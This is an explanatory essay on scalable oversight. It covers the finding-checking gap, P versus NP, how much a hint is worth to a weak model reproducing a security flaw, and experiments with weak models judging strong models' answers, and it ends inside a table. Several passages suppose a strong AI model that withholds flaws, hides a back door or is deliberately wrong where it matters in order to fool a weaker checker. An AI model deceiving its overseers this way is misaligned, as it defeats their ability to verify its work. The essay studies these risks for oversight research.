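# Whether Weak Models Can Check What Strong Models Discover

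## What it means to find, to check and to be given a hint

Some AI models now find mathematical proofs, software flaws and weaknesses in ciphers that less capable models would not have found. AI safety researchers want to know whether the less capable models can check these discoveries, and whether they could reproduce them from a hint. A school arithmetic problem can illustrate most of the terms used in both questions.

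The number 8051 is the product of two primes. A simple way to find them is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The 23rd prime, 83, is the first that leaves no remainder, and the quotient is 97. Checking the claim that 8051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how anyone found the factors. A hint that the smaller factor lies between 80 and 90 would leave only two primes to try, 83 and 89.

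A quite different hint, the words "difference of squares", would probably also have worked. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls being asked to factor 8051 in a high-school contest, in five minutes and without a calculator. Pomerance was confident of getting through the trial divisions up to the square root of 8051, which is about 90, but suspected that there was a clever solution, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever solution was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7² and factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

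### The terms

*Finding* means producing a correct result, such as a proof, a flaw or a counterexample, that nobody has supplied. *Checking* means deciding whether a proposed result is correct. Research papers mostly call these "generation" and "verification". The *finding-checking gap* is how much harder it is for a given model to find a result than to check it. For example, finding the prime factors of 8051 by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, while checking that the factors multiply to 8051 takes one multiplication. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

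The gap between finding and checking has more than one cause. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates a computational gap, as in factoring, from a factual gap, where picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it, and an aesthetic gap, where readers can recognise great prose that they could never write. New proofs and software flaws mainly involve the computational gap, so experiments on factual recall are only loosely relevant to them.

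The *strong* model is the one that found the result, and the *weak* model is a less capable one that has to check or reproduce it. The terms are relative, so the strong model in one experiment can be the weak model in another a year later.

A *hint* is information that narrows the search for a result without stating it in full. A *location hint* narrows down where to look, such as "between 80 and 90" for a factor of 8051, or the name of a file or function in software. Without one, a searcher can look everywhere, which for 8051 takes about twenty extra divisions. *System Over Model*, by the computer security company AISLE, describes small models scanning an entire codebase in this way.

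"Try a difference of squares" is an *idea hint*, which says what method or concept works. Exhaustive search usually can't replace it, because there is no list of all possible ideas to go through. Pomerance could put a limit on the number of trial divisions but not on the search for a trick. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a contestant who knows only four factoring tricks can try all four. An idea hint is also not always the more useful kind. Searching for a difference of squares is quick only when the two factors are close together. For 2041, which is 13 × 157, trial division succeeds at the sixth prime, while a search for a difference of squares has to try 40 squares, starting at 46², to find 85² − 72².

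### Scoring a checker

Suppose a model reads 1,000 functions in a program, and 10 of them contain a flaw. It flags 9 of the 10, so its *sensitivity*, the share of flawed functions that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 99 of the 990 sound functions, so its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound functions that it flags, is 10%. A programmer who opens all 108 flagged functions will find a flaw in only 9 of them, so the model's *precision*, the share of flagged functions that are flawed, is about 8%. If half of the functions had been flawed, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 90%.

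A checker can achieve high sensitivity by flagging everything. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small models one faulty function. They flagged it in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

A single accuracy figure hides the same problem. If nine claims in ten are true, a checker that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of whichever constant answer does better. A similar baseline matters when reading *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark paper that had models grade the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. It found that the models consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. The result therefore means that the models caught more bad steps than they rejected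 good ones, which is a weaker finding than "checking is easier than solving" suggests.

The item sought depends on the job. A bug hunter looks for faulty code, so flagging a sound function is a false alarm. For a referee looking for valid proofs, a false alarm is a broken proof flagged as valid.

### Why overseers and misusers both care

Developers train and supervise AI models partly by having people, or other models, judge their outputs. This works less well once the outputs go beyond what the judges understand. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that, in the words of *Confirmation bias* (2025), "enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system". Ansh, on the forum LessWrong, sorts tasks into those that people can do, those whose results they can evaluate but not produce, and those where they can do neither. The finding-checking gap makes the middle group possible.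 Ansh adds that the groups need not run in order of difficulty, since people may be able to evaluate work in cryptography but not in some equally hard field because more people have worked on cryptography for longer.

*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability or finding to more people and more models. A developer can restrict access to its strongest model, but it cannot recall an open model that people already run on their own machines. If a strong model finds a way into a widely used program, proliferation then depends on how much of the finding has to leak before a weak model can supply the rest. Developers already act as if such details matter. When Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped to expose weaknesses in internet cryptography, they withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines.

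The overseer wants to recognise a result when a strong model shows it, while the misuser wants to reproduce one from a fragment. They can also tolerate different mistakes. An overseer who accepts one false safety argument may be in serious trouble. Someone attacking a program can often test an attack by running it, so a weak model that is wrong nineteen times in twenty may still be useful, provided that failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them.

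### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

"The weak model can do it once it has been shown" can mean several things.

| Ability | What the model receives | With 8051 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a true result | A correct result | Accepts 83 × 97 |
| Rejecting a false result | An incorrect result | Refuses 79 × 101 |
| Completing a result from a hint | Part of the information | Gets to 83 from "between 80 and 90", or from "difference of squares" |
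| Finding a result unaided | Only the problem | Factors 8051 |

Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for another, and experiments have caught them coming apart.

A model can learn to recognise a fact well before it can produce it. Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. For part of the training, the models could confirm a fact well above chance but almost never produced it when asked. The experiments also showed that a model can recognise a true answer without rejecting a false one. When the researchers changed a fact and trained on the new version, the models gave the new answer to open questions but still confirmed both the old answer and the new one. They would have scored very well on a test that offered only the new answer. Scores also depend on which wrong answers a test includes, since "Banana" is much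 easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

How well a model solves problems also only partly predicts how well it rejects impossible ones. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models on mechanics problems and on altered versions in which one changed value or assumption made the problem physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than the load that would collapse it. The prompts didn't warn the models that a problem might be impossible. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. Across all 14 models, better solvers tended to be better rejecters (the rank correlation was 0.70). But the five models that solved between 13 and 19 problems rejected anywhere from 3 to 28, so choosing a checker from that group by solving score would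 have been close to guessing.

Yang and Wang also found that models can notice a flaw in a problem without rejecting it. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". A person reading the whole reply would catch this, but software that reads only the final status would miss it. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the impossible problems but also 14 of the valid ones, each time because the calculation was hard to do by hand. Its 10 correct rejections would look better than Opus 4.8's 7 if the false alarms were not counted.

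Proving an answer wrong can itself be a small discovery. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether models could find inputs on which incorrect programs fail. A problem's difficulty predicts well whether a model can solve it, but it showed no clear relation to whether the two best models tested, both from early 2025, could find an input that makes a wrong solution fail.

All of these tests use ordinary errors, but an overseer may also face a strong model that is trying to get a false answer accepted. Computer scientists who study proof systems have long had a separate requirement for that case, called soundness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a weak verifier that questions a powerful, untrusted AI model, the "prover". The protocol is sound if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect output, except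 with small probability. It must also be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct output. Soundness resembles a low false-alarm rate for a checker that looks for correct answers, but a low rate on a sample of honest mistakes does not establish it, because soundness has to hold against the most persuasive wrong answer that any prover covered by the guarantee could give.

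Whether a model can complete a result from a hint depends on the hint as much as on the model. A child who can multiply can check 83 × 97, and one who can also divide can use the hint "between 80 and 90". Neither can use "difference of squares" without some algebra. In software, too, a hint can give too little information to help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a test by the company Semgrep in which models that were told which file held a known flaw still missed it.

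### Two positions

One position holds that a supervisor does not have to be as capable as the system it supervises. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues for this in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are not good at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, a person can tell far more easily whether it is real. *Hard2Verify* finds some reason for optimism in its results, which suggest that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators. *Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes a similar proposal for safety research, in which AI models do the alignment research and people verify that the solutions work. Someone can hold this position without thinking that checking is always easy. The same chapter warns that a deceptive AI would make it much harder, and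 that an attacker needs only one security hole while a checker has to rule out all of them. Scalable oversight methods try to make the checker more likely to succeed by using the strong model's own abilities. Ansh mentions one such method, which makes the model argue against another copy of itself.

The other position is that a dangerous discovery can become easy to reproduce before anyone publishes it. The strong model's main contribution may have been to pick out the right function among hundreds of thousands of files, or to think of the right method. Once that part is known, a weak model has a much smaller problem to solve. Fort, whose company AISLE builds AI security tools, argues that cheap open models can already do much of the core reasoning about a flaw after someone has isolated the relevant code. Fort is making a point about defenders, who can use those models today, but attackers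 can use them too. People who worry about proliferation conclude that restricting access to the strongest models is not enough, and that a developer may have to guard a file name or the name of a technique as carefully as the finding itself.

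## Why checking can be cheaper than finding, and what a hint is worth

Both positions depend on the assumption that finding a result can take far more work than checking it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a precise version of this assumption, which nobody has yet proved.

### Easy to check, hard to find

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow introduces the idea with a Facebook example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An employee has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another, called a clique. Checking a proposed group is easy, because 300 people form 44,850 pairs and a computer can look up every pair almost instantly. Finding the group is much harder, because even 1,000 users could form more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster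 than trying them all.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether Facebook contains a clique of 300, a list of the 300 names is a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines NP through "nondeterministic" algorithms, which are allowed to guess. The two definitions agree because a correct guess can serve as the certificate.

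These are classes of yes-or-no questions, but a fast way to answer them could also be used to find the cliques. The employee could delete one user, ask whether a clique of 300 remains, put the user back if the answer is no, and repeat with the other users until only the clique is left. Similarly, in mathematics, a formal proof is a certificate for the claim that a theorem has a proof of at most a certain length. Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P = NP, an algorithm could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

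NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. Nobody knows of a short certificate showing that Facebook contains *no* clique of 300. Similarly, one input that crashes a program proves that it has a flaw, but there is seldom equally short evidence that a sound program has none. Interactive proof systems, on which AI debate is modelled, let a weak checker settle some of these negative claims by questioning a powerful prover.

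P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". On a single day in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that people had considered this problem a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a problem that is hard for them might still be easy for a computer.

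### What a proof would leave open

A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that no fast algorithm solves the clique problem for every possible network. But the proof might not identify the hard networks, and they might never come up in practice. The clique problem is *NP-complete*, meaning a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Computer scientists once took NP-completeness as a reason to give up on a problem, but Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve, or approximately solve, many practical instances of such problems. A proof that P = NP could also matter little in practice if the algorithm were too slow to use.

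An extreme example is an OpenAI model's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. For any such c, the new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough.

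Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. It is still one on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The result therefore won't speed up any calculation anyone ever runs, though it removed the basis for many theorems about which problems are hard.

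There is a more basic reason why complexity theory can't settle what a particular model can check. In the theory, the checker never makes a mistake, and any polynomial number of steps counts as efficient. A weak model does make mistakes, and if it misjudges one step in a thousand, independently each time, it will misjudge at least one step of a 2,000-step proof about 86% of the time. Measuring how well models check therefore requires experiments.

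### Is checking easier in general?

Jan Leike's principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that evaluation is easier than generation, is broader than P ≠ NP. Critics argue that people who draw the principle from complexity theory overlook a selection effect, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore mean only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. Wei's example, Sudoku, illustrates the gap well, but people choose it as an example because its solutions are so easy to check.

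The critics use halting programs as an example of a case where checking is harder than finding. A program halts if it eventually stops. It is easy to write one, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

The mathematics is right, but the comparison is uneven because the writer needs only one program, of the writer's own choosing, while the checker has to handle every program. If the checker only had to handle programs that are trivial to write, it could accept those without loops or recursion, which always halt, and most of the trivial programs would pass. The writer in this example also offers no evidence. If the writer claimed that the program halts within 1,000 steps, anyone could check the claim by running the program for 1,000 steps.

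Multiplication is a fairer test. A computer can quickly pick two 300-digit primes and multiply them, but there is no known practical way to check from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if whoever made the product also shares the two primes.

So an item on its own can be harder to check than to make, but the two examples don't show this for an item that comes with its evidence. If the checker can choose what counts as evidence, checking never has to take more work than finding, because at worst the checker can ignore what it receives and repeat the search. This doesn't help a weak model, which by assumption can't carry out the strong model's search. It needs evidence that it can use with its own abilities.

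This is also why an overseer should ask whether checking is feasible, rather than whether it is easier than finding. The best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano believes checking solutions is generally *easy*, which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than finding them. The essay concludes that if this is true, delegating work is viable in some deep and general sense. The weaker claim doesn't support this conclusion. A proof that took an expert a year to find might take three months to check, which is still too long for an overseer who has a weekend.

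### Who picks the item

The halting example shows why soundness matters. A checker that works on most programs is good enough when an honest colleague writes them, but someone who wants to fool it will look for the rare hard cases.

Much of the everyday evidence that checking is easy comes from cases where checkers are allowed to miss some errors. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and investigators often uncover fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, but nobody expects reviewers to catch every error or investigators to uncover every fraud. Few people would feel qualified to review a paper if missing one error meant death.

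Defenders of the principle accept much of this, but reply that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that few people would feel qualified to *write* a paper on those terms either. They think the attacker's main advantage is having only one problem to hide, and that a second model removes this advantage if it points to the problem.

A meaningful chance of catching a flaw may or may not be enough, depending on how much damage a single missed flaw could do. It may be enough for a model that writes a thousand routine patches, but not for one that needs to hide only one back door. Hints also help only with flaws that somebody reports. An overseer can fix each reported flaw and ask for more until the reports stop, but they could stop because the program has no flaws left, because the model can't find the remaining ones, or because it withholds them.

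### Rejecting whatever is unclear

An overseer can send back some hard cases instead of judging them. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.000001 inches. Settling whether it qualifies would take precise instruments and a decision about exactly what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. In the same way, someone who asked for a program that halts, and got one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can reject it without working out whether it would ever stop. Many websites only let users write in a format simpler than HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to check that a piece of HTML is harmless.

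The policy handles the halting example, but it depends on the checker recognizing when it is unsure. A borderline case looks borderline when nobody has designed it to deceive, but one designed to deceive may look clear. For example, a program may seem certain to run forever but contain a subtle trick that stops it.

The defenders expect that somebody could point out such a trick and that the checker would then see it. For example, they looked at some entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople can recognise the attack fairly quickly once somebody has explained it. The critics answer that nobody would notice a trick that was too hard to recognise, so the lack of known examples means little. They also mention juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on both sides point out the flaws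 in each other's arguments. But juries may be unreliable for other reasons, so this is weak evidence.

The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about unseen tricks, at least in software. Tricks vary in difficulty, so if some took a thousand hours to recognise after an explanation, others should take ten, and people could look for those. If the checker can't follow the explanation of a flaw, the accuser can still prove the flaw exists by breaking into the program. Flaws in many plans and safety arguments can't be demonstrated this way, so the critics' worry still applies there.

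Rejecting unclear solutions also requires that a clear one exists. Without one, a cautious checker rejects too much valid work, as gpt-oss-120b did when it rejected more than half of the valid mechanics problems. If the shortest known proof of a theorem runs to hundreds of pages, a checker that rejects every long proof will never accept the theorem. The policy makes sense when the strong model can produce a plainer version with reasonable effort.

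### The value of a location hint

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* illustrates the gap between finding and checking with a party. A shy guest wonders whether they know anyone in the room. The host suggests Rose, who is in the corner next to the dessert tray, and the guest can tell at a glance whether they know her. Without that hint about where to look, the guest would have to tour the whole room, so the hint's value is the searching it saves.

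Suppose that what we're looking for is in one of N places, all equally likely, and that checking each place takes c units of work. A search without a hint takes up to Nc units, and about half that on average. One *bit* of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. A hint of b bits therefore leaves N/2ᵇ places, which take up to Nc/2ᵇ units to search, so the hint reduces the maximum work by Nc(1 − 1/2ᵇ).

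At a party with 128 guests, the host's suggestion of whom to look for carries 7 bits of information, because 2⁷ = 128, and it saves up to 127 glances. Most of the saving comes from the first few bits. The first bit tells you which half of the room to look in and saves 64 glances, and each later bit saves half as many as the one before, down to one glance for the seventh.

Even a perfect hint can't save more than Nc, the cost of reading all N files at c dollars each. If a model can read each file in a 35,000-file program for an illustrative ten cents, reading them all costs $3,500. A hint that narrows the search to 50 files is worth about 9.5 bits and cuts the cost to $5. If the model always recognises the flaw when it reads the right file, keeping that hint secret adds at most $3,495 to the cost of an attacker's search.

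Models are not that reliable, but a version of the bound still holds, because file names come from a list. Someone without the hint can tell the weak model that the flaw is in file 1, then file 2, and so on through all 35,000. One of these prompts is the true hint, and the model will respond to it as it would to a leaked hint. This is true even if the model reads more carefully when it expects a flaw. But the model will also report flaws in some of the sound files, and someone has to sort through those reports. So a location hint saves at most the work of prompting the model about every file and checking its reports.

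Most searchers also have some idea where to start. *Guessing with a Bit of Help* (2018) explains that the best strategy is to guess in decreasing order of probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the flaw is in one of the 500 files that handle data from the internet. If that estimate is right and the expert starts with those files, finding the flaw takes about 3,750 file reads on average, compared with 17,500 in random order. Being told the exact file name therefore saves the expert much less reading than it saves a novice.

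Hints can also be wrong. *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) analyses a guesser who can first ask one yes-or-no question, but may get a wrong answer. Even a small error rate makes a precise hint much less useful. If a hint that narrows the search to 50 files is always right, the searcher needs about 25 looks on average. If it is wrong one time in ten, the searcher sometimes has to search the other 34,950 files too, which raises the average to about 1,775. That is still a tenth of the average without a hint. An overseer who takes hints from an untrusted strong model has to plan for such errors, which may not be random.

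Trying every candidate is practical only if the list is short enough. A 128-bit encryption key is one of 2¹²⁸ possible keys, too many for anyone to try. If 88 of the bits leaked, about a trillion keys would remain, and a computer testing a million per second could try them all in under two weeks.

### Why idea hints are different

When the missing piece is an idea, there is no list of files to read. An idea hint is a short piece of text, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10²⁰ five-word phrases, which would take about three million years to go through at a million per second. Testing an idea also takes much longer than reading a file, because somebody has to attempt the proof or build the attack. A failed attempt doesn't rule the idea out, since the execution may have been poor.

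A more useful measure is how often the weak model would come up with the idea by itself. If it does so in a fraction p of its attempts, it needs about 1/p attempts to find the idea once. Suppose it also carries out the right idea successfully one time in five. It then needs about five attempts with the hint and 5/p without it. If p is 1 in 100, it needs about 500 attempts without the hint, which a determined user may be able to run. If p is one in a trillion, the model has almost no chance of succeeding without the hint.

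The same measure explains why the bound applies to hints about locations but not to hints about ideas. A searcher who works through a list of N files will find the right one within N looks, even with poor intuition. There is no such limit for an idea that a model almost never thinks of, so a hint that supplies it can save almost any amount of work, unless the model can easily reach the result another way, as with trial division for 8051. Because p depends on the model, a hint that saves this year's open models an enormous amount of work may save the next generation very little.

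### False alarms

Sorting alarms can easily take more work than looking for faults. The example here is again a program with 35,000 files, now with 10 of them faulty. A weak model flags two thirds of the faulty files and 1% of the sound ones. All of these figures are illustrative, though researchers have scanned a whole operating-system kernel. The table compares searching the whole program with searching 50 files, one of them faulty, after a hint.

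| | Whole program | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 35,000 | 50 |
| Faulty files | 10 | 1 |
| Real alarms expected | about 7 | 0.67 |
| False alarms expected | about 350 | 0.49 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 58% |

The model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in both columns. Only the share of faulty files differs, rising from 1 in 3,500 without the hint to 1 in 50 with it. To reach a precision of 58% on the whole program without a hint, the model would need to cut its false-alarm rate about seventyfold, from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 7,000. A weak checker's main defect in a large search is that its false alarms outnumber its correct ones, and a hint fixes this without improving the model.

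If sorting each alarm takes $50 of an engineer's time, sorting all 357 adds $17,850 to the $3,500 cost of reading the whole program. With the hint, reading and sorting together cost about $63, so most of the saving is the engineer's time. The saving is smaller for someone who would accept any of the ten flaws, because an engineer who sorts the alarms in random order will reach a real one after about 45 alarms on average.

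A hint that narrows the search to 50 files doesn't make every checker useful. The small models in Fort's test flagged the faulty function every time, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. A model with those rates would raise about 33 false alarms in 50 files, for a precision of 3%. Its precision would reach 60% only if the hint left two candidates, one faulty and one sound. Narrowing the search also doesn't help a model notice a fault it would otherwise miss, so the model in the table still has a one in three chance of missing the faulty file.

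Automatic tests can partly replace a hint. If they can sort the 357 alarms by trying each suspected attack, at ten cents a try, checking them all costs about $36. Searching the whole program then costs little more than the $3,500 needed to read it, and an attacker who can afford that no longer needs the hint.

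## Experiments in which weak models judge strong models' answers

The simplest way to use a weak model as a checker is to show it a problem and a strong model's answer, and ask whether the answer is right. If weak models could judge well this way, without an opposing debater to point out mistakes or software to test each step, overseers would need little else.

Research on weak supervisors began by using weak models to label training data for strong models, rather than to judge their answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

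The weak models in those experiments supplied training labels and never judged the strong models' answers. A strong model can learn well from labels with scattered mistakes if it already knows enough about the task to pick up the pattern behind the labels. A checker's mistakes don't average out like this, because when it accepts a broken proof, the overseer is left with that proof.

### Stronger models make less visible errors

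In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models judge answers. They gave 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning to 14 open models and GPT-4o. Each model answered each problem 64 times, then judged a sample of the answers from all 15 models, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The judges didn't see the correct answers, which the researchers used for scoring.

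Judges accepted correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong answers. Judges may reject more correct answers on hard problems partly because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that gets the wrong answer will reject a right one. Such a judge makes no use of the gap between finding an answer and checking one, like someone who checks that 83 × 97 = 8051 by factoring 8051 again instead of multiplying.

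Strong models' errors were harder to catch, which is the most important result for oversight. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems don't explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per model for each problem. The same decline appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all judges.

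Case studies suggest that weak models' errors were easier for the judge to catch because these models often contradicted themselves. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it to a well-organised wrong answer.

A few mistakes in the answer key could make the decline look steeper than it is, though they seem unlikely to explain a drop from 68% to 17%. A strong model makes fewer real errors, so correct answers that the key marks wrong make up a larger share of its apparent errors. A judge that accepts those answers is right but is scored as fooled.

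A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily make the accepted answers worse, because strong models also make fewer errors. All the figures in the table are illustrative except the two catch rates.

| | Weaker model's answers | Stronger model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before checking | 50% | 20% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that the judge catches | 68% | 17% |
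| Wrong among accepted answers | 26% | 18% |

The stronger model's accepted answers are still more reliable, but the judge contributed very little to this. For the weaker model, 50% of all answers were wrong, compared with 26% of those the judge accepted. For the stronger model, the share fell only from 20% to 18%. If this trend continues as the gap in ability grows, an overseer will in practice be relying on the strong model's track record, which doesn't protect against a model that is usually right but deliberately wrong on the few answers that matter.

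Researchers don't yet know how far the trend continues. Zhou and colleagues also found it in models trained to reason at length, but all of their models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was trying to deceive the judge.

### When a better judge helps

Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit of a more capable judge depends on how hard the problems are. They measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, on which coin-flipping scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems (correlation above 0.9). On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 0.65, and on hard knowledge and verbal problems it barely rose.

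The researchers also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters, discarding every answer that the judge rejected. GPT-4o had its largest advantage on medium-difficulty problems answered by weak or middling models. Its advantage shrank on strong models' answers because both judges caught fewer errors. On verbal problems answered by the strongest of the three models in this comparison, each judge caught fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

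So a cheap judge can often replace an expensive one on a strong model's answers, but mainly because neither is much help.

The results also suggest that a judge can make a weaker model good enough to use in place of a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. An overseer may therefore prefer a weaker model whose mistakes are easier to catch, but only for tasks that model can do, which excludes discoveries that only the strong model can make.

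### Using several judges

Several weak judges may do better than one. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that combines weak judges to approximate a strong one. This works best when the judges make their mistakes independently. If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time.

Real judges differ in quality, so their votes need different weights. Suppose three independent judges are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right only 83% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. But setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is, and there may be few problems with known answers to test them on.

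We can estimate the judges' accuracies from how often they agree. If two judges are independently right with probabilities *a* and *b*, on correct and incorrect answers alike, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A judge with accuracy *a* has an *edge* of 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect judge. Twice the agreement rate, minus one, is the product of the two edges.

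In the example, the best judge agrees with the other two on 66% and 58% of answers, and those two agree with each other on 54%. The products of the edges are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the best judge's edge, so its edge is 0.8 and it is right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the judges do better than chance, but it doesn't use any labelled answers.

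The formula also fails badly when the judges make the same mistakes. If a strong model's errors are so well hidden that all three judges accept every answer, the judges agree 100% of the time and the formula rates each one as perfect. Testing the judges on even a small set of answers known to be wrong would expose the problem, but without that test, their agreement is weak evidence that the strong model is right.

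### Does the checker have to be stronger?

The usefulness of a second opinion thus depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, investigated this with seven small open models from five families. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers fed one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable it rated the answer's tokens, rather than asking it for a verdict. For example, if one model confidently but wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model may give "1942" a very low probability, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

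The score is called *cross-model perplexity*. If the answer has T tokens and the checker gives them probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T). An answer whose tokens each get a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. To see how well this detects errors, Gorbett and Jana calculated the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one. That chance is 0.5 for a useless signal. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 0.73 for perplexity and 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

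They then asked whether detection improved when the checker was much more accurate than the model it was checking. On MMLU, a larger accuracy gap made almost no difference (ρ = +0.12, where ρ is a correlation that runs from −1 to +1). On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, a larger gap helped (ρ = +0.63). On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, there was no significant trend (ρ = −0.22).

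Gorbett and Jana think that multiple-choice errors differ between model families, so a checker with different training can catch them without being more capable overall. For open trivia, the checker needs to know facts the other model doesn't, and a model of similar ability may have the same gaps. They conclude that scalable oversight researchers have been too quick to assume that a checker must be more capable than the model it checks.

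The data support only part of this. With about a dozen pairs of models, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.65. Also, no checker was less accurate than the model it checked. The best result among models of the same size, a score of 0.90 on MMLU, came from a checker that answered 72% of the questions correctly, while the model it checked answered 56% correctly. The pair that comes closest to testing a weaker checker was only one point apart on TriviaQA, and there the score fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance.

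A comparison with two other methods is less favorable to weak checkers. The table gives average detection scores for pairs in which the checker was more than five points more accurate.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, with a passage to read | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the checker whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Measure cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Have the checker answer too, and compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

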